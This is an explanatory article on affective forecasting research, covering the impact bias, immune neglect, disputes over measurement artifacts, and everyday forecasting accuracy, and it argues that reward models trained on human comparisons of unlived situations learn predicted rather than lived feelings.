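# Errors in predicting how unlived situations will feel, and what they mean for training AI on human judgments

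## Predicted feelings, lived feelings and ratings used to train AI

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. People do it whenever they choose a job, a town or a spouse. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and economists have compared these predictions with what people later report. People usually predict correctly whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they often misjudge how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. These errors matter for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems on human judgments, and anyone who judges a situation they have never lived through is partly predicting how they would feel in it.

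Suppose a developer wants a system to learn which futures people would want, and asks a rater which of two societies would be better to live in. In society A, machines do nearly all paid work, everyone receives a comfortable income, and people fill their days as they please. In society B, most adults still have jobs and incomes are lower. The rater may choose partly for reasons unrelated to feelings, such as thinking A unjust or too dependent on whoever owns the machines. But she also has to judge how life in each society would feel, and she has never lived in A. She imagines a day without work, finds it appealing or boring, and picks a society. In doing so she has also predicted, probably without noticing, whether she would still feel that way in her tenth year there.

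Public surveys relied on predicted feelings long before AI training did. Loewenstein and Schkade (1997), in *Wouldn't It Be Nice?*, pointed out that governments were starting to base policy on measured "public values", most famously in Oregon's rationing of health care. The surveys typically asked people how they would feel in health or environmental conditions other than their own, so a policy based on the answers can only be as good as those predictions.

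### The four parts of a forecast

*Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003), the main early review of the field, divides a forecast into four parts: valence, specific emotion, intensity and duration. A person can get any of them right while getting the others wrong.

People are good at predicting valence, which is whether a feeling will be good or bad, especially in areas where they have some experience. Wilson and colleagues staged a dating game in which students competed for a hypothetical date. Every student who made a forecast expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and the students who won were, on average, in a better mood than those who lost.

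People are also good at predicting which specific emotion, such as fear, anger or disgust, a simple stimulus will cause. Robinson and Clore gave people written descriptions of pictures, and the readers correctly predicted that a snarling wolf would frighten them more than a pair of kissing lovers, and that a filthy toilet would disgust them more than the wolf. Emotions in social situations are harder to predict. Woodzicka and LaFrance described a job interview to women and asked how they would react to three sexually harassing questions. The women mostly predicted anger and little fear. Sixty-eight per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 28 per cent said they would confront the interviewer or leave. Other women then faced the same questions in what they believed was a real interview. They reacted mainly with fear, and all of them answered every question without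 confronting the interviewer or leaving. Wilson and Gilbert attributed the gap to misconstrual, meaning that the forecasters had imagined a different and simpler situation from the one the interviewees faced.

Intensity is how strong a feeling gets, and duration is how long it lasts. The two are easy to confuse. People can separately misjudge how fast a feeling will rise after an event, how strong it will be at its peak, and how fast it will fade. Football fans, for example, overestimated how happy they would be the day after their team won. They may have expected too much joy at the final whistle, or predicted that joy correctly but expected it to last too long. Researchers can't tell which from a single measurement the next day. For the rater choosing between A and B, duration probably matters most, because people live in a society for decades.

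### Checking forecasts against experience

The basic test is to ask people to predict a feeling, have them report it later on the same scale, and compare the two. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert did this with first-year students whose university was about to assign them to houses at random. The students predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be overall a year later in various houses. Students who ended up in undesirable houses had predicted 3.43 on average, and those who ended up in desirable ones had predicted 5.96. A year later the two groups reported 5.37 and 5.45, a much smaller difference than they had predicted.

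Loewenstein and Schkade think the best design is usually to follow the same people over time, as Dunn and colleagues did, but they describe several problems with it. People may come to use the scale differently. A new parent who has since experienced real exhaustion may mean something different by "very unhappy" than she did before the birth. Making a prediction can also change the feeling, by setting the person up for disappointment or by becoming self-fulfilling, and some people may just repeat their old prediction to avoid the effort of introspection.

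Researchers can avoid these problems by taking predictions from one group and reports from another. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked people who had never been through a breakup how happy they would be two months after one, and compared their answers with reports from people whose relationships had ended. The first group predicted less happiness than the second reported. However, this design can't measure any individual's error, and people who have been through a breakup may differ from people who haven't in ways unrelated to the breakup. Loewenstein and Schkade tentatively favour a hybrid, in which half the participants make a prediction and everyone reports later. They are warier of asking people to recall what they once expected, because people tend to remember their expectations as closer to what happened than they were.

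All of these designs rely on self-report, and there is some evidence that a number on a seven-point scale does capture a feeling. In a version of the dating game, the experimenters offered participants a herbal drug that would supposedly lift their mood. Forecasters chose the dose they would want if they lost, and losers chose the dose they wanted now. The forecasters asked for significantly more, which matches the error on the mood scales. An experiment by Read and Loewenstein is less reassuring. People gave similar ratings of the pain of holding a hand in ice water whether they had just felt it, had felt it a week before or had never felt it. But when they were offered money to keep a hand in the water, those who had never felt the pain were the most willing to accept and those who had just felt it were the least willing. Apparently people can rate a pain accurately and still not know how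 it will feel.

None of these methods can be used for society A. Loewenstein and Schkade considered the follow-up design impractical for reactions to slow processes such as climate change, and a society that does not yet exist has no residents to serve as a comparison group. Researchers can only estimate how badly people forecast life there by extrapolating from cases such as houses and breakups.

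### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists use the word "utility" for how good an outcome is for someone. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue that the word has two different meanings. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a decision, which an observer infers from the person's choices. Experienced utility is the quality of the feeling while the outcome lasts. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The two toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him, but the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

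Kahneman and colleagues integrate instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment, over time to get a total. Under their axioms, an hour at a given level counts the same whenever it occurs. They also define predicted utility, a person's belief about the experienced utility to come, which is another term for an affective forecast. Someone who wants a pleasant life can only go by predicted utility when choosing, so if the prediction is off, even a careful choice will be off too.

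The gap between choice and experience also appears in people without amnesia. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, Redelmeier and Kahneman had doctors leave the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The added minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the procedure as better than the others did, because memory of an episode depends heavily on how it ended and very little on how long it lasted. People who choose based on such memories will not reliably pick the option that feels better to live through.

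Kahneman and colleagues' analysis covers only cases where someone has separately judged experienced utility to be a relevant standard. They do not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. Whether experienced utility is the right standard for judging a whole life or a society is a separate dispute.

### From Adam Smith to the 1990s

The idea that people misjudge how much their circumstances will matter to them is old. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, by Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, takes its epigraph from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), where Smith traced much human misery to "over-rating the difference between one permanent situation and another". Smith thought avarice leads people to overrate the difference between poverty and riches, and ambition the difference between private and public station. Because he was writing about permanent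 situations, his remark is closer to the choice between societies A and B than much of the later laboratory work, which mostly concerns events that happen and are over.

Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain, and economists largely kept that meaning through the nineteenth century before they began defining it by what people choose. According to Kahneman and colleagues, they made the change because feelings seemed impossible to measure and because a rational person's choices would reveal everything about them anyway. One drawback of the new definition was that it hid mistaken forecasts, because if whatever a person chooses has the most utility for them by definition, the choice cannot be wrong.

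In 1978 Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 recent winners of the Illinois lottery, 29 people recently paralysed in accidents, and a control group. On a five-point scale of happiness, the winners averaged 4.0, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The victims were clearly less happy than the controls, but the gap was smaller than many readers expected. Nobody had asked the winners or the victims beforehand to predict how they would feel, so the study did not measure forecasting error.

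Loewenstein and Schkade credit Kahneman and Jackie Snell with the first study explicitly about predicted feelings. In *Predicting a changing taste* (1992), Kahneman and Snell asked people to predict how their liking for plain yogurt and short pieces of music would change, then had them eat the yogurt and listen to the music every day for a week. Most people predicted that they would like these things less, even when they came to like them more or dislike them less. There was little or no correlation between the changes individuals predicted and the changes they experienced.

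By the end of the decade there was a recognisable field, which Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert named "affective forecasting". George Loewenstein, an economist, worked on how present states such as hunger affect predictions about later ones. Gilbert and colleagues ran six studies with more than a thousand people, on events ranging from a breakup to the denial of tenure, and collected both forecasts and reactions in each. This was an advance, since most of the early work had recorded only forecasts.

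### How comparisons train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of fitting a language model to human preferences. The field's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of its outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each output a single score. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty for changing too much. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and AI systems supply some of the comparisons that people once made.

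The raters do not hand over scores. They say which of two options they prefer, and the developers have to infer the scores from that. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of options A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. The probability that a rater picks A is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, about 73 per cent if A is one point ahead, and about 88 per cent if A is two points ahead. So if 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the fitted model should score A about one point above B. In training, each comparison adds a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 if the chosen option scores two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the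 total loss. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the loss, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of a real comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. Liu and colleagues stress that nobody ever observes the reward itself, only preferences like this one. That does little harm here, because anyone who doubts the rater can look up who holds the office.

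A rater choosing between societies A and B has no answer to look up. Her choice shows developers her decision utility, and if she is choosing by how life would feel, it depends on her forecast of those feelings. A reward model trained on many such choices (a value model, when the options are whole situations or futures) gets better at reproducing them, but its loss never depends on how anyone's life in A turns out. *RLHS* (2025), which proposes training AI on simulated hindsight, calls what such a rater supplies "foresight value", meaning the utility a person expects given their own prediction of what will happen.

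If raters mispredict how a situation will feel, a model trained on their ratings learns the prediction rather than the lived feeling. For example, a value model fitted to the forecasts of the students in the housing lottery would score the desirable houses far above the undesirable ones. It would accurately model what the students expected, even though the houses made almost no difference to their happiness a year later. Adding raters would help with random mistakes, which tend to cancel, but not with a mistake that most people make in the same direction, as these students did.

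## Overestimating how strongly and how long events will affect us

The students in the housing lottery expected its outcome to change their feelings more than it did. Psychologists call this mistake, the most common in affective forecasting, the impact bias. Gilbert and colleagues listed several possible causes in 1998. People may picture the wrong event, hold a mistaken theory about what makes them happy, or exaggerate how bad a failure would be to motivate themselves. They may also focus so much on the event that they forget what else will be happening in their lives. Gilbert and colleagues then set out to test another possible cause, which they named immune neglect.

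### How a bad feeling fades

Suppose a woman is rejected for a job. For a day or two she thinks about little else and feels awful. Then she starts to explain it to herself. The interviewer seemed distracted, the commute would have been long, and the firm may be in trouble anyway. After a while the rejection seems inevitable. She thinks about it less often, and it hurts less when she does.

Wilson and Gilbert divide this sequence into attention, reaction, explanation and adaptation. Forecasters tend not to think past the reaction. Before the letter arrives, the woman can easily imagine reading it and feeling crushed, but she doesn't imagine deciding afterward that she never much wanted the job.

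Gilbert and colleagues use the term "psychological immune system" for the excuses, reinterpretations and comforting beliefs that make people feel better after something bad. Immune neglect is the failure to foresee their effect. Most people know about these habits and readily spot them in friends, yet leave them out of their forecasts. Gilbert and colleagues suggest three reasons, which they did not test. A rationalisation may stop working once a person recognises it as one. Deciding in advance that a job isn't worth having would spoil the pleasure of getting it. And someone who expected to get over a failure easily might not work as hard to avoid it.

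People explain away an event only if it upsets them enough, so a small hurt can sometimes outlast a bigger one. Wilson and Gilbert point out that people try harder to come to terms with an insult from a close friend than with one from a stranger, and so may recover sooner from the friend's insult, even though it sounds worse.

### Breakups, tenure and an election

In their first three studies, which looked at events in people's ordinary lives, Gilbert and colleagues asked people how happy they were "in general", on a scale from 1 to 7. Levine, Lench and colleagues argue that forecasts look less accurate with this wording than when researchers ask how people feel about the event itself.

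In the breakup study, 532 students at the University of Texas gave usable answers. The 194 who had never been through a breakup predicted that their happiness two months after one would be 3.89. The 36 students whose relationships had ended in the past two months reported 5.42, no lower than the 5.27 reported by those who had never had a breakup. Single students were much better at predicting the effect of a new relationship. They expected 5.79 after six months, and students who had been with someone for up to six months reported 5.91. One weakness of the study is that some of the students who had been through a breakup had probably wanted it, while the forecasters may have pictured someone leaving them.

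Hardly any assistant professor wants to be denied tenure, so the tenure study largely avoided that problem. Thirty-three assistant professors predicted that their happiness over the first five years would average 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it. Former assistant professors who had learned their result in the past five years reported 5.24 with tenure and 4.71 without it. Both predictions were too extreme, and the one about failure was further off. For years six to ten, the forecasters expected 5.65 with tenure and 4.97 without it, close to the 5.82 and 5.23 that people reported. So they expected to recover, but more slowly than people seem to. The evidence is thin, though, because only seven people in the study had recently failed to get tenure.

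In the election study, researchers questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month after George W. Bush beat Ann Richards. Richards's supporters had predicted a happiness of 4.07 if Bush won, but they reported 5.33, slightly more than the 5.00 they had reported on election day. Bush's supporters had predicted 4.90 and reported 4.40, a gap that could easily be chance in such a small group.

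Voters in this study also reinterpreted an outcome they hadn't wanted. On election day, Richards's supporters rated Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor, and they expected to give him the same rating a month after a Bush victory. A month after he won, they rated him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his actions as governor can't explain the change.

Across the three studies, the average size of the error, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones. Immune neglect would produce this pattern, because people have no reason to explain away good news. But losing a partner or a job may also be a bigger event than gaining one, and these studies could not separate the two explanations.

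### Making a rejection easier to explain away

To test whether people foresee their own rationalising, Gilbert and colleagues staged bad events in two versions, one with a ready excuse and one without. If people do foresee it, they should predict that they will feel better in the version with the excuse. If they don't, they should make the same prediction for both versions, and the excuse should affect only the feelings of those who live through the event.

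The clearest of these experiments involved a job rejection. Ninety-one women at the University of Texas were told they could earn $25 for trying out products if they first passed a screening, in which they answered questions through a microphone for business students in the next room. For half the women, a single student made the decision, using questions that had little to do with the job. For the other half, three students decided, and they would turn a woman down only if each of them independently found her unsuitable. Their question sheet also explained why every question was relevant. All the women then received a rejection letter, which was easier to dismiss when it came from one student who had asked irrelevant questions than when it came from three who agreed.

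The women rated their happiness from 1 to 10 on arrival, just after reading the letter and ten minutes later. Before the letter came, about half of them also predicted the two later ratings. Whoever made the decision, they expected their happiness to fall by about two points and still be about two points lower ten minutes later. Just after the letter, these women's happiness had actually fallen by 0.40 points if one student had decided and by 0.68 if three had, which was not a reliable difference. Ten minutes later, the women judged by one student were back where they had started, while those judged by three were down by 1.26 points.

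In another experiment, students received disappointing feedback that they had the most ordinary of three personality types. The feedback came from either a computer program or two experienced clinicians who agreed with each other. Gilbert and colleagues expected the source to matter only to students who thought well of themselves, because the others would not be very upset.

The remaining experiment used an invented newspaper story about a baby who suffocated when his playpen collapsed. In one version the parents and babysitter had been careless, and in the other they had done everything right. Having someone to blame should make such a story less distressing, because it lets readers keep believing that careful people are safe. The 143 participants were all women, because the story had little effect on men in a pilot test.

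| Event and measure | Predicted, with excuse | Predicted, no excuse | Reported, with excuse | Reported, no excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality feedback: happiness from 1 to 7 after five minutes, students with positive self-views | 3.40 | 4.36 | 5.31 | 3.80 |
| Story of a child's death: rise in fear and worry on a 9-point scale | 2.21 | 2.42 | 0.12 | 1.34 |
| Job rejection: change in happiness on a 10-point scale after ten minutes | −1.90 | −2.00 | 0.00 | −1.26 |

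In all three experiments, the people who lived through the event felt better when they had an excuse. The forecasters didn't predict this difference, and in the personality experiment their predictions leaned the other way, though not reliably. The design rules out some rival explanations. The delays were only minutes long and the forecasters knew what the event would be, so they had little chance to picture the wrong event or to forget about the rest of their lives. A general habit of exaggerating would have affected both versions equally. If people had just been hiding their hurt out of pride, the women rejected by the panel should have hidden theirs too.

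The statistics are weaker than the table suggests. Immune neglect implies that an excuse makes more difference to people living through an event than to people predicting it. The direct test is the interaction between the excuse and whether people lived through the event or predicted it. In the personality experiment, this interaction was significant among students with positive self-views (p < .03), though the evidence that they differed from the other students was only marginal (p = .071). The interaction was not significant for the newspaper story (p = .25) or for the job rejection, where the test also included the time of the rating (p = .181). For those two experiments, Gilbert and colleagues relied instead on planned comparisons, which showed an effect of the excuse among people who lived through the event (p = .05 and .018) and no reliable effect among forecasters. But finding an effect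 in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. Some groups were also tiny. Only five students with positive self-views got the bad news from clinicians.

In the careless version of the newspaper story, the baby was also severely brain-damaged and had only two or three years to live, which may have changed how readers felt for reasons unrelated to blame.

Immune neglect also can't easily explain the whole error in the job experiment. The women expected to drop by two points as soon as they read the letter, but dropped by less than one. Either they began rationalising within moments, or they had overestimated how bad they would feel at first for some other reason. Gilbert and colleagues say only that immune neglect was one of the causes, which is as much as the data support.

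Hoerger (2012), in *Coping strategies and immune neglect in affective forecasting*, measured coping more directly. In mid-January, 325 students predicted how they would feel on the evening of Valentine's Day. On the day itself, they reported their actual mood and described what they had done. Eight raters with clinical training used the descriptions to judge how well each student had coped, for instance by seeing friends instead of brooding. Among students without a date, these ratings correlated 0.39 with actual mood but only 0.08 with predicted mood, so students who coped well had made much the same forecasts as those who coped badly. However, because students wrote the descriptions on the same day they rated their mood, a low mood may have made some descriptions sound worse.

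Other studies have found the same overestimate with different events. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, modelled a study of a Super Bowl defeat on the 1998 procedure. The 19 fans of the losing team who cared about the game had predicted that their happiness five days after a loss would be 3.95 out of 7, but they reported 4.89. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, a study of decisions about dividing resources, people predicted a negative feeling of 6.29 if someone rejected their offer, but then reported 5.78. Neither study varied how easy the event was to explain away. No one seems to have published a direct replication, which repeats the original procedure with new participants, of the three experiments that did.

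### Why good feelings fade too

Hoerger found immune neglect in students who had a date on Valentine's Day, although Gilbert and colleagues had expected in 1998 that it would distort only forecasts about bad events. The students predicted a mood of 8.24 out of 9 and reported 7.70. Their coping ratings correlated 0.47 with how they felt, but only 0.04 with how they had expected to feel. Even a pleasant evening can involve quarrels and disappointments, and these students had not allowed for coping badly with them.

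Wilson and Gilbert have a broader explanation that also applies when no one is upset. People try to understand whatever happens to them, and once they understand an event, it seems more ordinary. A student who gets an unexpected A is thrilled at first. Then she works out that she studied the right chapters and that the exam suited her. The grade starts to seem predictable, and she thinks about it less and enjoys it less. She looks for the cause, as she would after a failure, because knowing it may help her do well in the future.

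Wilson, Gilbert and two colleagues tested this by handing students in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, students were in a better mood if the card's text made it hard to tell why they had received the money. Other students, who were asked to predict how they would feel, expected to be happier with the card that made the reason clear.

### Why experience does not correct the error

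Even after many disappointments, adults often don't learn how quickly they recover, partly because they rarely make a forecast precise enough to be proved wrong. Someone who buys an expensive car expects to love it, but does not rate how much in advance and check that rating a year later.

People also miss the error because they misremember their forecasts as closer to what they ended up feeling. The Super Bowl fans, who had predicted 3.95 and felt 4.89, recalled having predicted 4.47. Meyvis and colleagues found the same pattern among 73 supporters of John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. The supporters had predicted that if Barack Obama won, their happiness with the result would be 1.89 on a 9-point scale. A week after the election they reported 2.73 and recalled having predicted 2.44. People seem to reconstruct an old forecast partly from how they feel now. When Meyvis and colleagues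 played students either cheerful Mozart or sombre Mahler, the Mahler listeners remembered predicting less happiness about Obama's nomination than the Mozart listeners did.

Meyvis and colleagues argue that misremembering an inaccurate forecast as accurate prevents learning, because people revise their beliefs only when something surprises them. In their test, students predicted that their enjoyment of a middling jellybean flavour would depend heavily on whether they had just eaten their favourite or least favourite, but when they tried it, the earlier jellybean made little difference. Some of the students then saw their old predictions again. When all the students made similar predictions about ice cream, those who had seen the reminder cut the expected effect by 31.8 points, compared with 11.9 points for the others.

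People can also misremember the feeling itself. Wilson, Meyers and Gilbert found that supporters of both George W. Bush and Al Gore overestimated how much the 2000 election would affect their happiness, and later remembered feeling as strongly as they had predicted. This doesn't always happen, or at least not immediately. The students Hoerger studied recalled their Valentine's Day mood quite accurately two days later. Extreme experiences are also easier to remember than typical ones. According to *Time heals all wounds?*, a study of beliefs about how feelings fade, this leads people to base forecasts on their worst breakup or best holiday.

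People who notice a mistake may still draw too narrow a lesson from it. Someone who enjoys a roller coaster she had dreaded may conclude that it was lower than it looked, rather than that she copes better than she thinks. People also avoid what they dread, so they seldom find out that it would have been bearable. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that this may be another reason forecasts of bad events are less accurate than forecasts of good ones.

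People can learn to predict their feelings more accurately when they can repeatedly test their predictions. People with claustrophobia usually overestimate how frightened they will be in a small space. Stanley Rachman and colleagues had them repeatedly predict their fear, enter the space and report how they felt, and their predictions improved within a few trials. A rater judging society A can predict how living there would feel, but can't live there and report how it felt.

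## How much of the error comes from how predictions are tested

The studies of breakups, tenure and the Texas election all asked people how happy they would be "in general". Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that many people misunderstand this question. Someone who has just imagined losing her job probably thinks she is being asked how happy she will be about losing it. Two months after she loses it, a researcher asks how happy she is in general without mentioning the job, and she answers about her life as a whole. Her two answers are about different feelings, so they could differ even if she had foreseen both perfectly.

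People's everyday feelings can differ greatly from their feelings about a particular event. Levine and colleagues cite a diary study in which people's day-to-day emotions were much the same a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as before. Yet the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks.

### Asking about the event itself

Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked students to imagine that Barack Obama had won and to predict, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be a few days later. Half were asked about their happiness in general and half about their happiness with the result. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the result, and John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

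After Obama won, a random half of the students reported their general happiness, and the rest reported how happy they were about the result. Among those asked about general happiness, both candidates' supporters had predicted more extreme feelings than they reported, by about half a standard deviation for Obama's supporters and nearly one and a half for McCain's. Among those asked about the result, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

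Predictions correlated 0.89 with happiness about the result but only 0.30 with general happiness. The 0.89 is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it looks, because the calculation includes both candidates' supporters. Obama's supporters expected to be much happier about the result than McCain's supporters did, and they were. That difference alone would produce a high correlation, even if no one could predict how their reaction would compare with those of other supporters of the same candidate.

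To check whether people misread the question, Levine and colleagues asked another group of students what they thought it meant. Of those who had answered the general version, 75 to 81 per cent, depending on how the options were worded, said they thought it was about the election result. These students had also predicted stronger feelings than those who read it correctly.

The exam study tested whether a clearer question would reduce the error. Two weeks before a midterm, students predicted how happy they would be in general if their grade was lower than they expected. Some first answered two extra questions: how happy they would be about the grade, and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students did get a lower grade than they expected. Those who answered only the usual question predicted a happiness of 4.42 out of 9 and later reported 6.36. Those who answered the extra questions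 predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03. The clearer version cut the average error by two-thirds, from 1.94 points to 0.63. The second group's predictions of how happy they would be about the grade itself were also close on average, at 4.34 predicted and 4.04 reported.

### The dispute over the older studies

Levine and colleagues then combined the results of 84 studies, covering 9,870 people, in a meta-analysis. They sorted the studies by how and when researchers asked people to report their feelings. In the table, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, and a positive number means people overestimated.

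| What people reported | When | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | After a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| Feelings in general | Immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| Feelings about the event | After a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| Feelings about the event | Immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted their conclusion, classified and coded others wrongly, and averaged over conditions meant to have opposite effects. Wilson and Gilbert's recalculation raised the third figure in the table from 0.37 to 0.53, and the fourth from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

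Each of those two rows is based on only seven studies, so recoding a few of them changes the answer. One disputed study was about a spring break holiday. Wilson and Gilbert counted the holiday as a good event for predictions of pleasant feelings and a bad event for predictions of unpleasant ones. In their rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) objected that Wilson and Gilbert had done this for no other event. They also pointed out that even with Wilson and Gilbert's coding, the error was larger for delayed questions about general feelings.

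The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. In the 1998 experiment with the newspaper story about a child's death, readers answered questions about the quality of the writing before they rated their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought those readers must still have been thinking about the story. Levine and colleagues had counted the questions as a delay, and they ran a similar experiment to see whether such a short interruption matters. Ninety-four people read a summary of a story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Other people read the whole story, and their ratings averaged 4.33 if they rated their feelings at once, 3.41 if they first answered the questions about the writing, and 2.93 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video.

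So even a short interruption makes a large difference, which supports the way Levine and colleagues sorted the studies. The result is weaker evidence that people predict their first reaction correctly, because the gap between 4.92 and 4.33, though not statistically reliable, was in the usual direction. If the feeling from a sad story fades so much in two minutes, even a perfect prediction of the first reaction is a poor guide to how someone will feel for the rest of the day.

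Wilson and Gilbert suggested instead that the extra questions changed the exam result by reducing focalism, the tendency to concentrate on one event and forget everything else that will be going on. Focalism would lead students to answer wrongly even if they understood the question, whereas Levine and colleagues argued that students had misunderstood it. The evidence favours Levine and colleagues. Both extra questions were about the grade, so they gave students no reason to think about anything else, and students who answered them expected to think about the grade as much as the other students expected to.

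### Getting the level right and getting the order right

All these comparisons measure absolute accuracy, which is how close the predicted level of feeling is to the level people later report. Relative accuracy is how well predictions rank people, days or events by the feeling that follows.

Suppose three students predict how unhappy they will be if they fail an exam, on a scale from 1 to 9. Ann predicts 9, Bob 7 and Cal 5. They all fail, and report 7, 5 and 3. Each prediction was two points too high, so their absolute accuracy is poor, but their relative accuracy is perfect, because the order is right and the correlation is 1. If they had instead predicted 3, 5 and 7, the average prediction and the average report would both be 5, and a researcher who compared only the averages would find no error, even though the predictions put the students in reverse order.

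The exam study had a somewhat similar result. The average prediction of happiness about the grade was nearly right, but individual predictions correlated only 0.31 with what students later felt. Levine and colleagues think the correlation was low partly because a grade "lower than expected" could be anything from slightly disappointing to a fail.

Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling compared the two kinds of accuracy in a 2012 meta-analysis. They reanalysed the raw data from 16 studies, in which 1,074 people had each predicted their feelings about an event and later reported them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, they concluded that people do better on relative accuracy than the usual comparison of averages suggests. Gosling gave the example of a clinic whose clients are generally less upset by a positive HIV test than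 they expected to be. The clinic could still use the clients' predictions to decide who is likely to need a counsellor most.

Such predictions would be useful but not very reliable. The average correlation in Mathieu and Gosling's meta-analysis was 0.28, so differences in what people predicted accounted for only about 8 per cent of the differences in what they felt.

### How strongly, how often and in what mood

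In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) separated three things that earlier studies had usually treated as one: how strongly people feel about an event, how often they feel that way, and how the event affects their overall mood. They expected people to predict the first well and the other two badly.

In their first study, 643 students made predictions about an exam grade and reported their feelings two days after learning it. On 9-point scales, they overestimated the strength of their feelings about the grade by 0.36 points, its effect on their mood by 0.55, and how often they would feel happy or unhappy about it by 1.16. The difference between the first two overestimates was barely significant. When asked the older question, about their feelings in general, the same students overestimated by 2.02 points.

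The second study gave clearer results. It followed 706 people through the 2016 US presidential election, leaving out those who thought a victory for either candidate would be bad. People predicted the strength of their feelings about the result almost exactly, with an average error of 0.04 points on a 9-point scale. They overestimated the share of the day they would spend feeling happy, or angry and scared, about the result by about 14 percentage points. They also overestimated the share of the day they would spend in such a mood, by about 8 percentage points in the week of the election and about 18 three weeks later.

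People therefore knew how they would feel whenever they thought about Donald Trump's victory, but they overestimated how much it would occupy them. Their error in predicting their mood grew over time, as one would expect if people fail to foresee how they will cope (immune neglect).

Levine and colleagues argue that predicting how strong a feeling will be often matters most for a decision. Parents whose child has died may feel extreme distress only when they think about the death, but they are right to keep their other children out of traffic. People also seem to use such predictions. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, voters in the 2020 US election said they had relied more on how strongly they expected to feel than on how often or for how long. That is reassuring for someone choosing a concert or dreading a dentist, but less so for someone choosing where to live, because she will spend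 most of her time there not thinking about the choice.

### Predicting ordinary days

Elections and bereavements are rare, and people may be better at predicting how they will feel on days like the ones they have already had. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, tested this with 209 people in Australia. At the start, participants predicted their feelings over the coming week. Every evening they predicted how they would feel the next day and then rated the day just past. A phone app also prompted them nine times a day to rate how they felt at that moment. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

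| Average rating | Predicted | Reported in the moment | Recalled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings, next day | 46.6 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| Negative feelings, next day | 29.5 | 23.7 | 29.5 |
| Positive feelings, next week | 46.7 | 43.4 | 48.9 |
| Negative feelings, next week | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.6 |

The errors in daily predictions were small. Compared with reports in the moment, people overpredicted positive feelings by about 3 points and negative feelings by about 6. Compared with what people recalled in the evening, the predictions were only about 2 points too high for positive feelings and had no reliable error for negative ones. Weekly predictions of negative feelings were much worse, about 16 points too high compared with reports in the moment and 8 compared with recall.

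How accurate a forecast looks therefore depends partly on when researchers ask about the feeling. Moeck and colleagues suggest that predictions are closer to recalled feelings than to feelings reported in the moment because prediction and recall both draw on memory, while a report in the moment draws on the experience itself. This explanation doesn't settle which of the two reports should be the standard for judging forecasts.

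People also had some idea of which days would be better or worse than usual, but most of the difference they predicted didn't appear. When someone predicted 10 more points of positive feeling than was normal for them, they reported about 2.6 more on average the next day, and the figure for negative feelings was similar. Predictions were much better at showing which people would have more positive or negative feelings than others.

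Puzzlingly, people who predicted a worse week reported more negative feelings in the moment but did not recall a worse week at the end of it. Moeck and colleagues point out that a programming error left them with only 157 people for this comparison. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the estimate was still precise enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the one with feelings in the moment.

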